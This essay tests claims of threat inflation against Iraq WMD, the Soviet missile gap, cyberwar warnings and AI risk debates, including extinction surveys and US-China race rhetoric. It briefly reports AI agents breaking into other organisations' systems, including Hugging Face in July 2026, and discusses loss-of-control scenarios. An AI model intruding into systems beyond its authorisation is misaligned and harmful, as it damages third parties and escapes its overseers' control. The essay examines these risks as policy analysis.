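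The Bush administration claimed to know that its worst-case assumptions about Iraq were true, whereas a cautious general might assume the worst on every point but would know that he was assuming it. In September 2002, President Bush stated as fact that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although a Defense Intelligence Agency report then in circulation said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons.

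The clearest double standard concerned Hussein Kamel, the general who ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995. Officials cited his statements as evidence that Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons. Before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration also published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department intelligence bureau's conclusion that the tubes were not for nuclear use. The government did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, after the invasion.

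The logic was circular because officials offered Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. The sourcing for the claim about the tubes was circular too. On 8 September 2002 *The New York Times* reported the nuclear explanation on its front page, relying on anonymous officials, and Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) points out that the administration had itself leaked the information Cheney was citing.

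The campaign worked. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent of Americans in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003. In one poll, 69 per cent believed Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which was more than the administration had claimed.

### The missile gap

An earlier American alarm, over Soviet missiles, can be checked against numbers. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many US politicians came to believe that the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, said there was a "very substantial missile gap". John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election and spoke of "gambling with our survival".

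| Who counted | Soviet long-range missiles |
| --- | --- |
| The US Air Force and its Strategic Air Command | 500–1,000 |
| The CIA, in the same period | 50 |
| US intelligence in September 1961, with satellite photographs | 10–25 launchers |
| Historians, for 1961 | About 4 |

The Air Force and CIA figures come from Brito and Watkins. The Air Force stood to gain from a high number because it could then argue for taking money from the Army and Navy to build more missiles. The CIA did not buy missiles, so it lacked this incentive. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that his staff needed about three weeks to establish that there was a missile gap in America's favour.

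The Air Force's estimate was at least 125 times the true number, but most definitions of inflation don't attribute the whole difference to exaggeration. The fair comparison is with what analysts without a stake believed at the time, and the Air Force's estimate was 10 to 20 times theirs. The CIA's own figure was about twelve times the true number, apparently through ordinary error or caution. Checking a warning against the facts afterwards therefore doesn't show how much of its error was inflation.

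### Why does it succeed?

Kaufmann attributes the threat inflation over Iraq mainly to the power of the presidency. The White House controlled the intelligence and had more authority than outside critics. Before 2002 most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq, meaning that it could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours. Instead of disputing this, officials shifted the debate to whether Saddam might attack America directly, and many people who trusted containment were afraid that he would. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann none of them questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

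The missile gap doesn't fit this explanation well. The alarm came from senators, a branch of the armed forces and an opposition candidate, while President Eisenhower, who had the best information, told Congress that the gap looked like a fiction. He still lost the argument, partly because much of his evidence came from secret spy flights.

Interest groups explain that case better. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an ambitious foreign policy concentrates its benefits on a few groups and spreads its costs across everyone else. Those groups have a reason to promote the threat, and few other people have enough at stake to organise against them. Brito and Watkins give the example of the B-70 bomber, which Congress defended during a similar scare over a "bomber gap". Seventy of the 96 senators had a major part of the programme in their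 states.

Psychologists argue that people can inflate threats without being cynical. People tend to attribute a rival's weapons to the rival's aggressive character and their own to their circumstances, and once they have formed a belief, they interpret new facts to fit it. Scholars who focus on national identity argue that a society's history and values determine which enemies seem believable, and that some arguments become so dominant that few people challenge them. Thrall and Cramer note that most scholars accept several interacting causes. If the psychologists are right, even a sincere leader may apply double standards, so sincerity is not a good defence against the charge of threat inflation.

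### From Iraq to cyberwar

Brito and Watkins, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, applied the concept of threat inflation to technology in 2011. They accepted that criminals and hostile states were a real danger to computer networks, but thought that warnings of "cyber doom" resembled the case for the Iraq war and could lead to needless regulation of the internet. Their colleague Adam Thierer soon extended the argument to information technology in general.

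One of their main targets was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser, and Robert Knake. The book describes a cyberattack that derails trains, sets refineries on fire, blacks out the country and kills several thousand Americans. Clarke and Knake wrote that several states could do this "today, in fifteen minutes".

Brito and Watkins found little to support this. Most of the attacks that a reader could verify had only flooded websites with traffic, making them unavailable for a few hours. Clarke and Knake also linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a computer worm, and a 2007 blackout in Brazil to hackers. Investigators had found that malicious software played no part in the first, and blamed the second on soot and dust on power-line insulators. Officials often warned that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands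 of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare these probes to people trying doorknobs.

They also describe who stood to gain. Defence contractors facing budget cuts had opened cybersecurity divisions. Communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command, including Bossier, Louisiana, which began building an $11 million "cyber fortress".

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls Brito and Watkins's conclusions incorrect. One weakness is that their test differs from Kaufmann's. He could compare the claims about Iraq with the judgements of inspectors and analysts who had examined the evidence. Brito and Watkins compare the claims about cyberwar with what the public could verify, when much of the evidence was classified. Their test can show that a warning lacks publicly available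 evidence, but not that it is exaggerated. They were right to ask for more declassification, and they accepted good evidence when they saw it. They called Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a verifiable threat after researchers had taken apart its code.

Events since 2011 have partly supported each side. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. In 2021 a criminal attack led the operator of the US east coast's largest fuel pipeline to shut it for several days.

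Brito and Watkins had dismissed as speculation the claim that China and other states had hidden "logic bombs", dormant destructive programs, in the American power grid. In February 2024 US agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases at least five years earlier, and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The agencies described access rather than planted bombs, but this was much closer to Clarke and Knake's warning than a reader of Brito and Watkins would have expected.

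Still, no known cyberattack has killed thousands of people or blacked out a whole country for weeks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its missiles and drones did far more damage to the country's power grid than its hackers did. Clarke and Knake were broadly right that the systems were vulnerable, but so far they look wrong about the scale and urgency of the danger.

### Can anyone tell at the time?

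Realist scholars of international relations doubt that people can recognise threat inflation while it is happening. An estimate that looks absurd afterwards may have been reasonable when it was made. A government that has just suffered a surprise attack, for example, has good reason to consider the worst case. Krebs and Kaufmann disagreed in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005) about the role of public debate before the Iraq war. Thrall and Cramer cite Krebs for the view that people usually cannot know at the time which estimates are implausible.

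Kaufmann argues that critics could have refuted nearly all the claims about Iraq before the war. This is convincing for nuclear weapons, because plants that enrich uranium are large and hard to hide, and IAEA inspectors had almost unhindered access from December 2002 to March 2003. They visited 141 sites by 7 March and reported no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which a country can make in small, mobile facilities. Kaufmann concedes that many experts thought Iraq might well have such programmes, and that nobody could be sure before the war that it did not. The claims about these weapons were exaggerated because they were presented as certain.

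His markers also help answer the objection, because three of the four concern how people argue rather than whether they turn out to be right. An outsider could have checked some of them before the invasion.

| Marker | What an outsider needs | Available before the Iraq war? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implausible claims | The views of disinterested experts | Partly: the inspectors reported in public, but most official dissents were secret |
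| Worst-case pattern | The leaders' public statements | Yes |
| Double standards | The evidence they withheld as well as what they released | Mostly not |
| Circular logic | The leaders' public statements | Yes |

Reliance on worst cases is easy to see, but it can also come from sincere caution. Double standards are stronger evidence of threat inflation, but they usually become visible only after leaks or declassification. Before then, outsiders can often show that leaders' arguments for a threat are weak, but they can seldom show that the threat is smaller than leaders say.

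It is also unclear how often sound warnings would show the markers of threat inflation. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, studied early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the Iraq war as cases of inflation. Kaufmann wants scholars to study failed attempts at inflation too, but a proper test would also include warnings that came true. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, writes that there is a long tradition of overstatement when leaders prepare the public for sacrifice, and leaders may overstate real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Before September 2001, Clarke had warned two administrations about al-Qaeda. If those warnings also had a worst-case pattern, they would have counted as threat inflation under Kaufmann's definition.

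## Are warnings about AI a case of threat inflation?

Two very different warnings about AI have drawn the charge of threat inflation. Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some critics of AI of "fear appeals and threat inflation", mainly over human extinction, though it grants that many others make levelheaded arguments. Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares the missile gap with warnings that China may win a race for AI. Kaufmann's four markers can be used to test both warnings.

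### Which claims go beyond the evidence?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because the scenario depends on dubious assumptions and the AI would have to overcome many physical limits.

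Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined the dangerous kind of AI as conscious, and one claimed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The review is good evidence that much of the journal literature is weak. But the reviewers left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate, so they did not test the best arguments.

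Kaufmann's marker concerns what disinterested experts would consider plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes any study of AI in international relations as "drastically incomplete" if it ignores loss of control. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They were estimating AI's ability, which is only the first step towards extinction. Ananya Karanam of University College London reports that when her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what keeps them up at night, the answers were very different from the headlines about doom. This does not show that the researchers consider extinction impossible, because people can worry more about likely harms than about unlikely catastrophes.

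The claim that AI could cause human extinction therefore falls within the range of expert disagreement. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses a certainty that far fewer experts share, so it fits the marker of threat inflation much better.

Jacob Helberg, a member of a commission that advises Congress, made the equivalent claim about China in November 2024, when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Lovely searched the commission's new 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), considers the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors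 trying to win. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Hawks can reply that Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. China is plainly a close competitor, but Helberg's claim was narrower, and the commission published no evidence for it. Lovely does not claim to know that it was false.

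### Assuming the worst

In its 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". To a sceptic, this assumes the worst about whether machines will surpass people, whether their aims will conflict with ours, and whether anyone could stop them. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, calling it speculative science fiction.

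This pattern is weaker evidence of inflation than the one over Iraq. The questions about Iraq were mostly separate, but a machine that can outsmart people is also harder to stop, so a bad answer to one question about AI tends to make bad answers to the others more likely. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which safety rules lead to a beneficial AI. Even if the three questions were independent, with the same invented one-in-four odds as in the Iraq example, the chance of the worst answer to all three would be 1 in 64, which is far too low to justify certainty about extinction but does little to weaken the case for precautions against it.

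Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the line as an example of the case for racing. That case holds only if China wants AGI, could get it first, and would gain a lasting and decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

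The hawks' best answer, that nobody can be sure and that losing to China might be irreversible, supports precautions against losing control of AI just as well. The most extreme warnings about China also depend on superintelligence, so anyone who dismisses it as science fiction cannot consistently say that the free world's survival is at stake.

### Double standards and circular arguments

In a 2024 report for the US government, the consultancy Gladstone AI said that AI could pose "an extinction-level threat to the human species". Dark Reading's *Unfounded Fears* objects that the report used comments such as "80% of people feel AI could be dangerous if unregulated" to stoke fear. The objection is fair if the comments were meant as evidence of danger, because few people who cite public alarm this way would accept public calm as evidence of safety. A defender could reply that the figure shows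 only that voters would accept regulation.

The same commentary has a clearer double standard of its own. It complains of an "extreme lack of evidence" that AI is dangerous, but gives no evidence for its claim that new laws would probably put the United States on "the losing side of an AI arms race".

The White House has made a similar choice. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI oversight in May 2026. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China. Officials may reasonably consider danger from a rival state more likely than an AI takeover, since states have a long history of rivalry and no AI has ever taken over a country, but that does not justify demanding proof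 of the AI danger while taking the danger from a rival state for granted.

Some arguments about superintelligence also look circular. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 was meant to prevent catastrophe from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A sceptic may object that such a system is dangerous only because its critics have defined it as able to defeat every safeguard. But the claim that people could not control such a system if it existed leaves open whether anyone will build one. The reasoning becomes circular when someone treats a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. People who warn about loss of control should therefore be able to name a test result that would reassure them.

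An AI race with China can begin because people believe there already is one, whereas repeating the claims about Iraq's weapons did not make them true. Helberg's commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI because China was supposedly racing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" gives China a reason to join in. Americans could then cite China's response as proof that they had been right. This makes the warning about China harder to judge afterwards, since a race in 2030 would not show that there was one in 2024.

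### Who holds the secrets?

Kaufmann names five conditions that helped the Bush administration persuade the public. These conditions fit the warning about China much better than the warning about loss of control.

| Condition | Iraq, 2002–03 | AI escapes control | China wins the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders change the question | From containing Iraq to preventing an attack on America | From faulty products to human survival | From whether AI is safe to who gets it first |
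| Those who warn control secret evidence | Yes | Partly: developers know their own models best | Partly: the government has intelligence on China |
| Those who warn have the president's authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Press, experts and opposition fail to challenge them | Largely | No: experts argue in public | Partly: both US parties talk of a race |
| A recent shock makes people less sceptical | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | ChatGPT, then the incidents of 2026 | The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 |

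In 2002 the White House wanted action against the threat it described, but it has mostly resisted restrictions on AI. The order that Trump finally signed in June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If people who fear loss of control are inflating a threat, they are doing so without the main advantage Kaufmann describes.

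Frontier developers do have part of that advantage. They see test results and unreleased models that nobody else can examine, and they decide what to publish, much as an intelligence service does. But a developer is reporting on its own product rather than somebody else's weapons, so the US Air Force during the missile gap is a closer match, because it too had a stake in its own estimate. The comparison is still imperfect because developers have reasons to understate a danger as well as to exaggerate it. A frightening result may attract investors, but it may also bring lawsuits and regulation.

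Outside testers could check AI developers' warnings, as nuclear inspectors checked claims about Iraq. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American non-profit, test frontier models, in some cases before release. If their results match a developer's warning, the charge that the developer inflated the threat becomes much weaker. Testers can also find that a company has played down a danger, a possibility that is easy to forget when the debate is framed around threat inflation. Some incidents also have witnesses outside the developer, such as Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

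Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, AI testers usually depend on what a developer agrees to show them. Under the September accord, companies promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the text sets no standards for the controls. Testers can also examine only existing models, so they can check a claim that a current model finds security flaws but cannot confirm or refute a prediction about a superintelligence.

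The June order may also give the government secret information of its own. It requires the National Security Agency and other bodies to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A future administration that wanted tough restrictions, or a crash programme to beat China, could publish the results that helped its case and withhold the rest. It would then be in a position much closer to that of the White House in 2002.

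### Securitization

In the 1990s, a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed securitization theory, which describes how an issue becomes a matter of security. A person or body with authority presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or humanity, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts this claim. The theory does not address whether the danger is real, so showing that someone has securitized AI does not show that they have exaggerated its dangers.

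*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied the theory to 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. The researchers coded passages by theme and distinguished threat-based texts, which name an enemy and justify exceptional action, from risk-based texts, which look for causes of harm and propose precautions. A 2019 report by a national security commission on AI referred to China 696 times. In that report, 10.67 per cent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34 per cent regulation. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 1.60 per cent concerned militarization and 20.32 per cent regulation.

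Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to rivalry with China and to the missions of the institutions that wrote the texts. A defence body tends to look for adversaries, while an administrative body tends to look for things to regulate. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the contrast unsurprising, and 25 hand-picked texts cannot show how common each style is. Their classification of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as threat-based is also doubtful, because the statement names no enemy and asks for no exceptional measure beyond making the risk a priority.

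The study is more useful on consequences. A government that fears Chinese spies may force AI companies to guard their models better, which also keeps the models from criminals. One that fears a Chinese victory may cut corners on safety or, in an extreme case, attack a rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based policy within ordinary politics, and note that many proposals, such as making developers report test results, can be justified without calling AI an emergency. Drug companies and aircraft makers already work under similar rules.

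Governments may also mean different things when they call AI a security problem. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words cluster around "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word was most strongly associated with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States, and "stability" in China, where one word covers both safety and security. Governments' shared alarm at summits is therefore poor evidence that they fear the same thing.

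*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that securitization is easier when people have no direct experience of the technology, because nothing they know contradicts the threat. Visa limits on Chinese AI researchers, which the paper counts as a successful securitization, fit this prediction. Warnings about loss of control fit it less well, because the US government has responded mostly with voluntary measures even though nobody has direct experience of superintelligence.

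In *AI and Cyber*, published in 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer argues that officials are treating AI as a security threat too early in cyber policy. He compares AI to cyberwar. Two RAND Corporation analysts announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and he writes that fear then outgrew the evidence for decades and drew attention away from more ordinary dangers. He worries that governments will now treat AI as a matter for deterrence and provoke needless escalation. He also thinks that AI may help defenders at least as much as attackers.

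Johansmeyer is right that a policy of deterrence makes little sense before anyone knows what AI attacks look like. His other evidence is weaker. He complains that writers on AI threats rely on words like "could" and "may", but any honest forecast has to use them, and he himself says that premature securitization "could" lead to escalation. He also wrote before AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Those intrusions were far from a catastrophe, but they give officials real cases to work from. Nobody has to believe in a cyber apocalypse to prepare shared defences, such as the June 2026 order's clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.

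### Race rhetoric and regulation

AI companies and their allies in Congress have used fear of China to argue against regulation at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. In a submission to the government that year, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Abiri, who collected these statements, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows companies down, and that moving faster makes the country safer.

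Abiri doubts all three assumptions, and his doubt about the first is the best supported. If rivals can nearly close a gap in thirteen months, a few months gained by dropping a safety rule will not produce a lasting lead. A supporter of racing can reply that small leads matter if AI soon begins to improve itself. That may be true, but it is an argument about superintelligence, and it is subject to the same uncertainty that sceptics point to when others use such arguments to support regulation.

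Abiri criticizes threat inflation but slips into it himself. He writes that deregulation will give adversaries "perfect tools for information warfare", put bioweapon capabilities "in everyone's hands" and guarantee the use of AGI that nobody can control. Each claim gives the worst-case answer to a separate question and states it as a certainty. Together they fit Kaufmann's second marker about as well as Aschenbrenner's essay does.

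### What is there to count?

Analysts could settle the argument over the missile gap by counting missiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Developers also keep changing the systems being measured, so an estimate that was too high in January may be too low by December. A warning can therefore look inflated and later prove correct, even if no one has learned more about the original model.

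Analysts can check claims about a race with China by studying Chinese models, chips and spending. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past, which shows that such errors can be found. Warnings about loss of control are harder to check because there is no such rival to study. The danger would come from systems that the people issuing and hearing the warnings may or may not build, and how dangerous those systems are depends partly on whether people act on the warnings.

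The framing also treats each threat separately, although AI threats compete for attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues, as Luccioni and LaCroix do, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, though the protests against data centres suggest that this distraction is limited. The fear of China affects the fear of losing control more directly, because slowing down to make AI safer looks reckless to anyone who believes that second place means defeat. Tsinghua CISS (2025) describes experts from China, the United States and Europe agreeing at conferences that AI threatens everyone, while countries return to fierce competition as soon as the panels end.

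Kaufmann noticed a similar combination in the case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration exaggerated the danger from Saddam Hussein and also predicted a short, cheap occupation, which hardly anyone challenged before the war. A politician who exaggerates the danger of losing to China can likewise play down the danger of racing, and someone who looks only for inflated threats would miss that second mistake.

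## Is fear of AI catastrophe out of proportion to the evidence?

Kaufmann could show that US officials had exaggerated Iraq's nuclear programme because inspectors had looked for it. Nobody can inspect an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so a sceptic who calls fear of one excessive needs an estimate of its probability that comes from neither the alarmed nor the sceptics. Without such an estimate, each side will use its own and conclude that the other has misjudged the danger.

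Insurers and engineers usually estimate risks by counting past events, such as floods and lorry crashes. AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, and there can never be past human extinctions to count. The usual signs of disproportion, such as invented figures, can show that an argument for a danger is bad, but not how large the danger is.

Estimates of the risk therefore rest on judgement, and the people who know most about AI also have a stake in the answer. AI researchers may overrate the power of a technology they chose to work on, or may not want to believe that their work could kill people. Professional forecasters have less at stake but know less about AI. The best substitute for a disinterested estimate is probably to ask several of these groups and see how far they agree.

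### What do researchers and forecasters estimate?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. One question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest survey, run in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

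Researchers disagree more than these averages suggest. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them put the probability at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

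In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the rise from 5 to 10 per cent is weak evidence that the danger has doubled.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and about a tenth replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results are too high. People who choose to take part in something about AI risk can be very unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard whose average estimate was 50.5 per cent before the event began. But Portfolio also notes that the survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, who now publish less in the journals and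 conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey looks less robust than it is because people have misunderstood its method.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts the more precise question of how likely AI is, by 2100, to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and is then still only a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

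The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) put it at 70 per cent. The median for the general public was 35 per cent. A panicking public would probably give a higher estimate than the experts, though people might still overestimate the risk of extinction while underestimating that of smaller disasters.

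Many similar-sounding estimates refer to different outcomes. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Their definition of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which the Forecasting Research Institute counts as a smaller harm. IDM also cites an earlier tournament run by the institute, in which the estimated probability of human extinction from AI this century was close to 3 per cent.

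The estimates of people inside AI companies are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three:

| Person | Probability of extinction | Period | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
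| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to AI Impacts' question. The median was 10.0 per cent, and nine-tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models were trained on text that includes the human debate, and presumably the surveys too, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

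### How much concern would be proportionate?

Even a reliable probability would not show how much concern is right. Suppose that governments treated AI catastrophe as seriously as they treat road safety. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people would kill 830 million. At a probability of 2 per cent by 2100, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is 0.02 × 830 million, or 16.6 million. Spread over the 74 years from 2026, that is about 220,000 a year. The same method gives very different results at other estimates:

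| Estimate of the danger | Expected deaths a year | Concern equal to that for road safety would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 by 2100 (an invented sceptic) | About 110 | About 10,000 times too high |
| 2% by 2100 (experts, slow progress) | About 220,000 | About 5 times too high |
| 10% by 2100 (experts, rapid progress) | About 1.1 million | About right |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years (the low end of Hubinger's estimate) | 83 million | About 70 times too low |

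The calculation is crude. It uses the lowest death toll that the experts' question allowed, gives a death in a global catastrophe the same weight as a death on the road, and leaves out future generations and whether any precaution would work. But the level of concern is the same in every row, so whether it is excessive depends entirely on the estimate.

A sceptic who thinks governments should worry less about AI than about road crashes can accept the 2 per cent estimate, but must then explain why progress will be slow. That is harder than it was a few years ago because AI is already helping to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

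Some forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect regulation to prevent a disaster, as a reader of Hanania's essay suggests. If so, their optimism is not an argument against regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute found some support for this explanation. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030.

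Another of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, because both are far too high to accept. Researchers can want a slowdown without thinking that catastrophe is likely. This may be why more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

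### The case that AGI is a myth

Some sceptics object to putting any number on the danger. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. She is right that it is a personal judgement, but so would be a sceptic's 1 in 100,000, and refusing to give a number does not make the danger zero.

Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, has a more fundamental objection. Mueller argues that AGI is a myth that distorts policy, and that belief in it rests on three fallacies:

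- General intelligence. People assume that a machine can be intelligent in general. Computers perform particular tasks, and success at many of them does not add up to a single power that can grow without limit.
- Anthropomorphism. People credit machines with goals, desires and a wish to survive. Animals have these because they evolved, while people design and build machines for their own purposes.
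- Omnipotence. People assume that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power. Acting in the world also takes energy, equipment, money and the cooperation of others, which a machine does not gain by calculating faster.

If Mueller is right, the experts surveyed are estimating the probability of something incoherent, and their answers show only how far the myth has spread. Luccioni and LaCroix make the related argument that a test score measures performance on certain tasks, and that people often wrongly infer a broader ability from it, as they do with IQ.

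The omnipotence fallacy is Mueller's strongest point. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes a similar argument about biology in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He says that if a clever design were enough to produce a working organism, designing drugs would be very easy. Extinction would also be very hard to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so even a disaster that killed billions could leave survivors. This is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than a lesser catastrophe.

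The other two fallacies do less to rule out a catastrophe. A system could do enormous damage without being good at everything. It also doesn't need desires, because a program can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen target.

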